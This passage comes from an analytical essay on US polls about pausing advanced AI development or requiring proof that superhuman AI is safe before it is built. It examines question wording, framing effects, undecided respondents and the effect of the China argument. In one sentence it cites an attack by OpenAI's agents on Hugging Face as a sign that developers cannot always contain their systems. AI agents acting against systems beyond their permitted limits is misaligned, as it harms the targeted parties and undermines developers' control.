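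The estimate comes from 2,444 people on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. When they signed up, respondents knew only that the survey was about "current attitudes", which should have stopped it from attracting people with a special interest in AI. The researchers modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, education, party and state, and used the model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. This method can correct for too many young graduates in the sample, for example, but not for every way Prolific users might differ from other people.

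Elsey and Moss suggest that support may have been lower in their survey than in YouGov's polls because their wording was more neutral. That is possible, but YouGov's experiment gives some reason for doubt, since support was still 60% when people read both sides. That is 9 points higher than Elsey and Moss found with their own balanced question, a somewhat larger gap than chance would usually produce.

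The neutral option probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. Only 4 of the 9 points went to people who took no side, and opposition was 5 points higher. The two organisations' recruitment methods may have mattered, as may the change from "more than 1,000" leaders to "some". Because several things changed at once, the survey is weaker evidence for the effect of any one phrase than for the finding that supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents under different wordings.

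Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether AI should have a federal regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An estimated 70% said yes and 21% said no. The question was about regulation, but the comparison to the FDA suggests something close to a proof-first rule, because the FDA requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before a company can sell it.

Support for the agency was 19 points higher than support for the pause. At least 19% of adults must therefore have wanted the agency without supporting the pause, and at least 21% wanted both. Some people in later polls also wanted strict checks but did not want to stop the work.

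People also seem to have supported the two proposals for somewhat different reasons. Those who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction more likely were more likely to support a pause. Support for the agency also tended to rise with worry and the perceived likelihood of extinction, but these links were too uncertain to rely on. Perhaps people need to be fairly alarmed to want a pause, while an agency like the FDA seems sensible even to those who expect AI to be useful.

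Alarm can't fully explain support for a pause, though. An estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, so at least 23% must have supported a pause without worrying much. Also, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 31% who expected the reverse.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the agency, but the survey found no party difference on the pause. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. If so, a question about a pause enforced by law might have divided the parties even in 2023.

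Support for an agency like the FDA varied between polls, as support for a pause did. Elsey and Moss report that when Monmouth University asked a very similar question in January 2023, 55% were in favour and 41% were against. Support was 15 points higher in the April survey. That difference is almost as large as the 18-point gap in support for a pause between the April survey (51%) and YouGov's first poll (69%).

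### News coverage about AI risk

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran a study that gave people much more information than a sentence about a letter. It recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, in groups of 50, and asked for their views before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI. The material included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, a CNBC item in which the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for a pause, and a TIME article that called for shutting down AI development.

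People could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to two questions about a pause. One was whether laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. The other was whether the government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

| Proposal | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | "Yes" or "maybe" before | "Yes" or "maybe" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
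| laboratories pause | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| government moratorium | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

Support for a pause by the laboratories rose by 15 points, more than the 4 points YouGov found for mentioning the letter. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large among 300 people who answered twice. But the study had no comparison group that read or watched something unrelated. Some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which is easy when the same question is asked before and after a video about the danger of AI.

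The effect also depended on the material. After the CNN and CNBC items, 54% of each group said yes to a pause by the laboratories, while the share saying yes fell after a Fox News item. With only 50 people in a group, the margin of error for a single result near 50% is about 14 points, so these figures are a poor guide to which item was most persuasive. They do suggest that different kinds of information about AI risk have different effects. In a video where a scientist argues for a pause, viewers hear a case for the policy in the question as well as information about risk.

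Before seeing anything, only 24% said yes to a pause by the laboratories, compared with 57% in YouGov's bare question the same month. The "maybe" option probably accounts for much of the difference, since 37% chose it. The samples also differed. One commenter on the study pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that the Observatory had not weighted its results to match the population. The Observatory replied that its sample was big enough to detect large changes, which is fair, but a larger sample of the same sort of people would not have been more representative.

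The material raised support for a voluntary pause by laboratories and for a government moratorium by similar amounts. Among people who wanted laboratories to pause, the share who also wanted a government moratorium grew from 70% to 80%. The study had no question about requiring proof of safety, so it can't show whether the same material would have raised support for such a rule by more or less.

### Hearing both sides of a debate

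The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on an issue and asks them to judge strong arguments for and against a proposal before giving their final opinion. Experts with opposing views review the text to check that it is balanced and uses the best arguments available.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Program for Public Consultation, contains the full questionnaire from its survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before general use if they make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. The government or an independent body would check them for bias, security problems and violations of regulations.

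This was a proof-first proposal, although testing a lending program for bias is much easier than proving that superhuman AI is controllable. Respondents judged five arguments for the proposal and five against it. Supporters argued that companies were cutting corners to beat competitors and that AI had already wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Opponents argued that caution would hurt innovation, that existing laws were enough and that federal officials might build their political bias into the tests.

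Between 77% and 84% of people found each argument for the tests at least somewhat convincing, and between 59% and 69% felt the same about each argument against. At the end, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. The 69% figure was for the warning about political bias, so at least 48% of adults must have found that warning at least somewhat convincing and still favoured the tests.

People can call an argument "somewhat convincing" without being strongly persuaded, and some may have done so just to be agreeable. The share who found an argument "very convincing" is more informative. It ranged from 33% to 47% for the arguments in favour and from 19% to 25% for those against. People were willing to grant that opponents' arguments had some merit, but they seem to have given more weight to supporters' arguments.

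Some of the final 79% majority were also unenthusiastic. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% gave the proposal 6 or more, so at least 9% of adults favoured the tests while finding them no better than tolerable.

These results don't show how much the arguments changed people's minds, because everyone in the survey read them. For a rough comparison, the researchers asked about the same idea in 2026 without the arguments. In the short wording given in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?*, people read that certain AI programs make important decisions, then said whether new ones should have to "first pass a government-designed test". The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports support of between 71% and 85% across 11 states and 28 congressional districts.

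The 79% from the 2025 survey is well within that range. If a long debate usually destroyed support for tests, support would probably have been much higher in the surveys that skipped it. But the surveys differed in their respondents, dates and proposal details, and the short version did not explain what would happen to a program that failed. The researchers also chose policies for the 2026 surveys because members of both parties had supported them in earlier polls, which makes their continued popularity less surprising.

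The result has also been steady. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, 81% favoured the tests after a similar debate. About three-quarters also wanted the United States to work towards an international agency that could monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects. Respondents had read that some experts feared such AI could become uncontrollable, while others thought these fears were exaggerated. This proposal was closer to the subject of superhuman AI, but it called for regulation and did not say development would have to stop.

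The Maryland researchers do not advocate particular policies, and their survey materials don't name an outside funder, so their surveys are useful evidence that testing isn't popular only because advocacy groups leave out the objections. The researchers did not present the arguments for and against a pause in the same way. Support for a pause might not hold up as well, because opponents could make a stronger argument about lost benefits: a pause would stop work on helpful systems as well as harmful ones.

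### When slowing down helps China

The argument that restrictions would let China take the lead played little part in these debates about testing. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a survey that put this argument to voters directly. McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for America's New Majority Project from 11 to 14 May 2024.

Voters first said, by 66% to 19%, that they preferred policies that limit AI development to policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible". They then read that China and its ruling Communist Party could take first place in AI if the United States slowed down. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose China taking the lead and 36% chose rapid development at home. When asked about international limits on AI, 74% said they had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party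 to comply.

The pollster then repeated the opening question. This time 33% wanted AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points, and 50% wanted limits. The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

According to the project's report, 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favour of rapid development. That is the net change, and the number who switched could be higher because some people may have moved in the opposite direction. The survey also had no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China. Repeating a question that begins with "Now" invites people to reconsider, although some may have kept their first answer to look consistent. The 14 points are therefore only a rough estimate of the China argument's effect.

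The size of the change varied a lot by generation, as the project's charts show.

| Generation | "As quickly as possible", before | "As quickly as possible", after | Limits, before | Limits, after | China's leadership is the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | 55% | 53% | 23% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
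| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | 73% | 52% | 49% |

The youngest voters barely changed their answers, and they were also the least likely to see China's leadership as the greater risk. Older voters had supported limits the most, and many changed their minds. This makes it more plausible that concern about China caused the change, since repeating the question should have affected the generations more equally. Party made less difference than age. The share who wanted the fastest development rose by 16 points among Republicans and by 12 among both Democrats and independents.

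These questions were about limits in general, not about a pause or proof of safety. A voter who wants limits might mean anything from a labelling rule to a complete halt. The China argument might well reduce support for a pause more than support for requiring proof, because a pause gives a rival more time to catch up than a safety test does. The same objection would apply to requiring proof for superhuman AI if nobody could provide it, but this would affect support only if voters realised it.

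America's New Majority Project is a political initiative led by Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. It uses polling to find issues and language that appeal to voters. In its advice on using the AI poll, the project fairly concludes from the figures that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development remains a minority position.

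### When caution protects America

The following month, the AI Policy Institute also asked 1,040 Americans about international competition, but presented caution as a way of protecting the country. TIME reported that 75% in both parties preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

The careful approach in that question meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone who cared mainly about beating America's enemies could choose it. The other option offered the advantage of being first, but the question apparently did not warn that being careful might leave the United States behind China.

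Another question from the same poll mentioned the race more directly. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to enforce safety restrictions and tough tests, so that no country could build a powerful system. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The question was about regulation, but a rule that stopped every country from building powerful AI could have the same effect as a worldwide pause.

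Each sponsor's wording favored its own side. America's New Majority Project told voters that slowing down could hand the lead to China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, assumed that America was ahead and could stop other countries from catching up, which would remove the main worry about China. Even so, support for the restrictive option was 50% in both polls. The share who wanted speed was 33% after the warnings about China and 23% when America could use its lead to enforce restrictions.

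The two polls show that a question can mention China in different ways, and the effect probably depends on whether people think a restriction would weaken America or its rivals. The matching 50% doesn't mean that half of Americans hold a firm view that no mention of China can change, because the polls offered different policies, and 27% chose neither option in the AI Policy Institute's question, compared with 17% in the other poll.

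Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option but also thought giving the industry free rein was risky. He thought they wanted a "third way" of continued development with guardrails. That interpretation fits the support for testing better than the majorities for a pause in other polls, and his institute has a reason to prefer it because it promotes guardrails.

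In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, the case against shared international safety standards also mentioned China. Opponents warned that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while China continued without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%, and independents by 60% to 16%.

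By comparison, 77% of adults in the Maryland researchers' 2026 national survey favoured working towards a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. That is 22 points higher than support for shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but much of the gap could come from the treatment of undecided people rather than from the opposing arguments. In the institute's poll, 19% were not sure. Among those who took a side, 68% supported shared standards, which reduces the gap to about 9 points. The opponents' case included several objections, so China may account for only part of what remains.

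### Eight questions about oversight

The same June 2026 poll tested whether support for federal oversight of AI persists when the wording changes. The AI Policy Institute reports that support ranged from 59% to 78% across what it calls eight framings. On every question, people who chose oversight outnumbered those who rejected it by at least five to two.

But the eight questions were mostly about different proposals. The 78% preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation, while the 59% supported letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks. Another question was about whether companies or the government should set safety standards. The 19-point range therefore reflects differences between the proposals as well as the effect of wording.

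The institute says it gave different versions of some questions to separate parts of the sample. Its published results don't list the size of each group for the eight questions, so readers can't tell which differences, if any, are between randomly assigned groups.

Three of the questions are comparable because they were all about a government review of advanced models before release. Support was 65% for a formal review, 65% for a required review over a voluntary one, and 68% for a review over light-touch oversight, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Their similarity is the best evidence in the poll that support for checks before release can hold up when the question is reworded, although the same voters may have answered all three and wanted to be consistent.

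Support also depends on who would do the checking. On the national security question, it was 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats, even though Democrats were more likely to choose strict rules on several other questions. The question described work the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and 94% of Democrats disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Some Democrats may have liked the idea of testing but not the people in charge of it.

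In the poll's other results, the option with mandatory safeguards always came first, but it didn't always win a majority. When people chose between two kinds of data centre in their area, 73% preferred one whose AI systems were subject to guardrails and 6% preferred one with no AI rules. When the alternative was no data centre, 47% accepted the centre with guardrails and 38% preferred no centre. A local data centre raises issues beyond AI safety, but the result suggests that guardrails may not satisfy everyone who asks for them.

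The AI Policy Institute designed and ran the poll itself. To check its methods, it had paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its earlier questions word for word, and it reports that the results were close. An unusual sample is therefore a less likely explanation for the institute's high figures. The comparison can't show whether the wording was neutral, because YouGov's respondents read the same questions.

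## Answer options, trade-offs and weakly held opinions

People often accept policies other than the one they like best, so two polls that seem to disagree about whether Americans want to stop work on advanced AI can both be right. In September 2026, Data for Progress found 68% support for a temporary halt combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence. About a week later, on 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

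### When slowing down is an option

If a pollster asks only whether people support or oppose a pause, the alternative is to leave things as they are. Many people whose first choice is slower development will then support a pause because they prefer it to no change. The format also encourages agreement, which may be one reason most adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll supported both slow development and an immediate pause.

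If a poll offers slowing down, someone who would otherwise support a pause can choose that and no longer counts as a pause supporter. This middle option also attracts people who are fairly content with AI but a little uneasy about it. Slowing down was popular in 2023 too, with far more support than an enforced pause in the AI Policy Institute's July poll.

Slowing down also suits people with mixed feelings about AI, which were common in a CBS News poll. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI. A person with both views might see a slowdown as a way to reduce the danger and still get advances such as new medicines.

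In Quinnipiac's poll from later that month, 30% chose stopping and 47% chose slowing down, which suggests how much the middle option could matter. If Quinnipiac had asked only whether people supported or opposed stopping, support could have been anywhere from 30%, with everyone who preferred a slowdown opposed, to 77%, with all of them in favor, assuming nobody else's answer changed. A majority for stopping would have required support from fewer than half of the people who preferred a slowdown.

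The CBS News headline is therefore weak evidence that most Americans would oppose a halt if it were the only proposal. Majorities for a pause in support-or-oppose questions also don't show that a pause is most people's first choice. A support-or-oppose question would be more useful to a member of Congress voting on a bill, and a list of options would be more useful to someone drafting it.

The wording of each option also matters. Quinnipiac's option was to stop until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety, and an option that just said "stop" might have attracted fewer than 30%.

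### Choices with a stated cost

Pollsters can also ask people to choose between two options and mention the drawbacks of each. In each of three polls that did this in 2025, about four in five people chose the more cautious option.

The first poll, by Axios Harris, asked whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, or develop it quickly and accept mistakes along the way (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). The second, by Gallup, asked about government priorities (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The third, by Fox News, asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage risks to the United States and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) gives the results.

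| Poll, 2025 | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | create AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs | develop AI quickly, even with mistakes | 77% | 23% | none reported |
| Gallup | maintain rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
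| Fox News | develop AI carefully to manage risks | develop AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | none reported |

None of these polls measured support for a halt, because companies would keep developing AI under every option in the table. Someone who wanted all work on superhuman AI to stop would probably have chosen the cautious option as the closest available, and so would someone who wanted a modest slowdown. Someone who was happy with the present pace but disliked the idea of a rush might have chosen it too.

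Gallup's question made it especially easy for that last group to favor rules, because the choice was between *maintaining* and *reducing* them. A person who thought the existing rules were good enough could be counted in the 80%. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which rules people wanted to maintain.

Many of the 80% who wanted to keep the rules also had a reason to oppose a pause. In the same poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults must have held both views. An American pause could threaten that lead unless other countries paused too, whereas safety rules might only reduce it.

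The Fox News results suggest that some people who favoured a careful approach to AI didn't want the government to enforce it. Balara reports that 28% of voters thought the technology industry itself should oversee AI, and about 10% thought nobody should regulate it. Even if everyone who preferred rapid progress was in one of those two groups, roughly 18% of voters must have wanted a careful approach without a government regulator. It seems unlikely that most of them would support a pause enforced by law.

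In these questions, the downside of caution was also mild (later breakthroughs), while the downsides of speed were fairly serious (mistakes or fewer protections). A question about a halt would need to mention a bigger downside, such as losing years of progress on useful systems, to show how many people would accept that loss.

What the answer options mention can change which age groups are most cautious. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 91% of baby boomers in the Axios Harris poll preferred the slow approach, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. But in the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely to prefer caution than voters aged 65 and over. The obvious difference is that the Fox News question mentioned China. In the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, older voters were also much more likely than the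 youngest to change their answers after reading about China.

Support for caution seems to fall when a question mentions regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a 2026 survey in which 59% preferred strict regulation to limit risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Demand Progress found almost the same split, 57% to 24%, when it asked about more government oversight. In both surveys, support for the cautious option was about 20 points lower than support for going slowly, being careful or keeping existing rules. The questions differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense if some people want companies to take more care but don't want officials to have more power.

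### People who are not sure

In the Axios Harris poll, 23% chose the fast option, compared with 9% in Gallup's. This may be partly because 11% told Gallup they were unsure. When a poll has no "not sure" option, people without a view have to choose another answer, and they may not divide in the same way as everyone else.

Two surveys about the pace of AI give a better idea of how unsure respondents answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 16% were not sure about the pace in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put a similar question to 2,140 adults in late September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report three answers that add up to 99%, so hardly anyone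 fell outside them.

The last two columns of the table show what Pew's result would have been if the people who weren't sure had split in the same proportions as everyone else, or equally among the three answers.

| Pace of AI | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September | Pew, unsure divided in proportion | Pew, unsure divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| About right | 19% | 27% | 23% | 24% |
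| Too slow | 2% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Not sure | 16% | – | – | – |

AP-NORC's results are much closer to what Pew would have found if people with no view had picked an answer at random. If the undecided people had split like everyone else, AP-NORC should have found about 75% saying "too fast", but the two surveys' headline figures were almost the same, at 63% and 64%. The clearest sign of this is the share saying "too slow", which was four times as high in the AP-NORC poll as in Pew's.

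The comparison is imperfect because opinion may have changed in the seven months between the surveys, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States. Still, it is a reason to be careful with percentages that exclude undecided people. For example, excluding them from YouGov's August 2023 poll raises support for a six-month pause from 58% to 75%, but if they had all had to choose and had split evenly, support would have been about 70%.

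People who haven't made up their minds can go uncounted in a poll that doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer. In a CBS News/YouGov (2026) survey from May, 71% answered yes to one question and 29% answered no, and practically all of the 2,064 respondents chose one or the other. Those who would have said they didn't know had to pick a side or skip the question.

The way pollsters record doubts can also hide them. Pew Research Center (2026) explains in the notes to a June 2026 survey that when "not sure" isn't a listed option, it counts people who say on the telephone that they don't know as "no answer", along with people who refuse to answer. A reader who sees 2% under "no answer" can't tell how many more people would have said "not sure" if they had been offered it.

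### Converse's argument

Some people who choose an answer may not have much of an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many people gave a different answer each time, though the national totals hardly changed.

When people were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well, because there was more time for opinions to change. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions on this question and the rest answered more or less at random.

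Critics, including the political scientist Christopher Achen, later argued that Converse had underestimated the public. If a question is vague, a person with a stable opinion might interpret it differently on different days and give inconsistent answers. Both explanations could apply to polls on AI, since few people have had a reason to decide how long a pause should last and many of the questions are vague.

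"Too fast" is a very common answer in polls about the pace of AI, but its share varies widely, so the agreement between pollsters is weaker evidence against Converse's argument than it first appears. In addition to the Pew and AP-NORC polls, an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. However, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a figure of only half from a September poll of voters. The range is therefore about 21 points, roughly as wide as the range of support for a pause in 2023.

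Even perfect agreement between polls would not show that people hold firm opinions. If a third of Americans answered every poll at random, the totals would still come out about the same each time, as they did among Converse's respondents.

The size of the majorities is better evidence. Suppose that some of AP-NORC's respondents picked one of its three answers at random, with a third of them choosing each. Only 8% of all respondents said "too slow", so at most 24% were guessing, and at most 8 points of the 64% who said "too fast" came from guesses. On that assumption, at least 56% of adults chose "too fast" for a reason.

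The same calculation is less reassuring for a pause. When YouGov asked its bare question in April 2023, 57% supported a six-month pause and 22% opposed it. If people without a view split evenly between the two answers, up to 44% of respondents could have been guessing, and only 35% would have been certain to hold a real opinion in favour. That extreme case assumes that nobody sincerely opposed a pause. Random answers can't explain the 35-point lead for support, but a tendency to agree with the question could explain some of it.

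People therefore seem surer that AI is moving too fast than they are about how to respond. That fits the two studies in which answers shifted by about 15 points after a single article or video about AI risk, or after a few questions about China. Opinions that change so much in a few minutes are probably not very settled. But these people had received new information or arguments, so the shifts aren't the random changes that Converse described.

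A direct test would be to ask the same people about a pause and a proof requirement, then ask them again several months later without giving them anything to read. If support stayed at 65% but a third of respondents had switched sides, a politician would be unwise to rely on that support.

### Questions repeated over time

Some pollsters have repeated questions about AI in general. This gives another way to check whether the answers mean anything, because people who answer at random wouldn't all move in the same direction. The Fox News question in the table goes back two years, and the others compare 2025 with 2026.

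| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% | 63% |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% | nearly 40% |
| Bentley-Gallup: trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| Quinnipiac: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

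All five changes are towards more concern. Several are too small to mean much alone, and Gallup describes the fall in trust as not large. The 10-point rise on Quinnipiac's education question and the 7-point rise in worry in the Fox News polls are harder to attribute to chance. The rise in the Fox News polls was widespread but reached 13 points among voters under 30.

People also seem to be forming opinions. In Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of people giving no answer fell between April 2025 and March 2026 from 15% to 9% on education, from 16% to 13% on government regulation, and from 14% to 11% on whether businesses are open enough about their use of AI. If this continues, the results from 2023 will become a poorer guide to current opinion.

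Concern about AI has not risen steadily. Semafor reports that attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup series improved for two years before turning more negative in 2026, and Gallup still found more trust in businesses than in 2023 or 2024. Answers to a YouGov (2026) question on how AI would affect the economy did not change significantly between September 2025 and February 2026.

These questions are about worry, trust and harm, so they can't show whether support for a pause or a proof requirement has grown. A more worried public might want either of them, or just stricter rules for schools and employers. YouGov's 2023 question comes closest to a repeated pause question, and support was about the same in August as in the split-ballot experiment only four months earlier.

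### Party differences and votes

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, Republicans were 17 points less likely than Democrats to prefer a ban to no regulation. This may be because Republicans see less need to hold AI back, rather than because they dislike the word "ban". The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap without asking about any restriction, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

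The partisan gap almost disappears when the question is about a goal. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Both parties also supported the AI Policy Institute's proof-first statement almost equally. People can want AI under human control but disagree about whether its present pace threatens that.

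It is less clear whether any of these views affect how people vote. Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a May poll in which 40% of voters thought it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it was very urgent. But people can call an issue urgent without putting it ahead of prices or healthcare.

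Not many people saw AI as a reason to choose one party over the other, either. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Someone who cares a lot about AI but distrusts both parties on it may vote based on other issues. A pollster could measure the effect more directly by describing two candidates who disagree about a pause, taxes and healthcare, and randomly varying their positions. This would show how many votes a candidate gains or loses by supporting a pause.

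## Whether supporters know the requirement could stop development

Large majorities say companies should show they can control superhuman AI before they build it, but it is unclear how many of those people realise that such a rule could stop development immediately. If most do, politicians could reasonably treat the majorities as support for a halt. If most expect companies to pass the test and carry on, many might turn against the rule once development stopped.

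### How a proof requirement becomes a halt

The argument that a proof requirement is equivalent to a pause has four steps:

1. Under a rule on development, a company may work on superhuman AI only after it has proved that the AI is safe.
2. At present, no company can provide that proof.
3. If the rule took effect today and companies obeyed it, all work on superhuman AI would therefore stop.
4. The halt would last for as long as no company could provide the proof.

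The claim that no company can provide the proof is the easiest one to dispute. Supporters of regulation make it in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 report, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July is consistent with it, because a developer that can't always contain its present systems would struggle to show that it could control far more capable ones. But whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as proof. A company might qualify within months if a regulator accepted good test results, but perhaps no company ever would if the regulator required something close to a mathematical guarantee. Poll questions rarely specify the standard, so a respondent who imagines a lenient one can support the rule and sincerely deny that it would stop development.

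The company also has to convince whoever judges its proof. It might have good evidence and still wait years while officials, rival experts or courts argued about it.

If nobody could provide the proof for the next two years, the requirement would be much stricter than a six-month pause on the same AI, because it would stop the same work for at least 18 months longer. If one company provided the proof after two months, the requirement would be milder for that company, which could start work four months earlier than under the pause.

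None of this applies to a rule that covers only release, such as the one in Demand Progress' poll.

### Reasons to back the requirement and oppose a pause

Someone who expects proof soon can support the requirement and oppose a six-month pause without contradiction. If they think there is a 90% chance that proof will take two months and a 10% chance that it will take two years, they expect the requirement to cause an average delay of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 24 = 4.2 months, which is shorter than the pause. If they were only 70% confident of proof in two months, the average would be 8.6 months, which is longer than the pause. The two delays are equal at a confidence of about 82%, so a modest disagreement about the state of safety research could put two people on opposite sides.

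Another person might accept that proof is far off but want careful companies to be allowed to continue. A pause would stop every company, however good its safety work. Under the requirement, the first company to provide proof could go ahead while its competitors waited, which would give all of them a reason to fund safety research.

Trust in the regulator also matters. People who trust it to recognise good evidence may expect the requirement to cause a fairly short halt, while those who think officials would keep asking for more may prefer a pause with a fixed end. The second group could support a six-month pause and oppose the requirement. People can therefore support either policy and oppose the other without being confused, even if pollsters might suspect inconsistency.

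### When a gap in support is a framing effect

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the group that read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose it in another group, which read that 400 people would die under that programme. Both descriptions meant the same outcome, so different beliefs about the outcome could not explain the change.

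Polls on AI don't meet that standard. A proof requirement and a pause have the same outcome only if nobody can provide the proof, and respondents have to guess whether anybody can. If 69% supported the requirement and 64% supported a pause, the extra five points could come entirely from people who expected companies to pass the test. Those people would have believed that the two policies led to different outcomes, so the wording need not have misled them.

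The gap is a framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's strict sense only if people support one rule more than the other while understanding that both stop the same work for the same length of time. Even then, some people might have a reason for their preference, such as thinking it matters that companies have to prove their AI is safe, even if the practical result is the same. Researchers could check by showing people both descriptions, explaining that the rules would have the same effect, and asking whether they want to change either answer.

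### The missing experiment

No published poll appears to have told people that a proof requirement would stop work now because no company can meet it, or to have asked supporters whether they expect it to stop anything. Among the closest questions, Quinnipiac's mentioned only a slowdown. Those from the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute made clear that work would stop, but they called the policies a ban and a pause, so their results can't show how supporters of a proof requirement would react to learning that it would stop work.

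A split-ballot experiment with four groups could fill the gap.

| Group | Proposal | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| A | The law should require companies to prove that superhuman AI is safe before they develop it. | none |
| B | The law should require companies to pause the development of superhuman AI until they prove that it is safe. | none |
| C | same as group A | No company can provide this proof at present, so all work on superhuman AI would stop until one can. |
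| D | same as group B | same as group C |

The pause in this experiment lasts until AI is proven safe, so the question combines a pause with a proof requirement. A six-month pause would not work because the groups would be judging halts of different lengths.

Comparing A with C would show how many supporters the requirement loses when people learn that it would stop work. Comparing C with D would come close to a strict test for a framing effect, since both groups would read that the same work would stop until the same condition was met. If A had more support than B but C and D had equal support, the most likely explanation would be that people in group A had expected companies to pass.

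Some respondents would not believe the extra sentence, and some companies would probably dispute it. The pollster could avoid that problem by asking people to *suppose* that no company could provide the proof for five years. The pollster could also ask all four groups, "If this became law tomorrow, could companies continue to develop superhuman AI?" The share of supporters in group A who said yes would most directly measure how many don't expect a halt.

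The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose that true support is 64% in one group and 69% in another, the same as the Future of Life Institute's results for a pause in 2025 and a conditional prohibition in 2026. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group would have to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.05² ≈ 1,390.

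The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Four groups would require about 5,570 people in total, or about 8,360 if weighting produces a design effect of 1.5.

Showing that the information had closed the gap would require more people, because chance would affect all four results. If support was 69% in group A and 64% in the others, each group would need about 2,840 people, or roughly 11,400 in total before weighting.

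### California's Proposition 15

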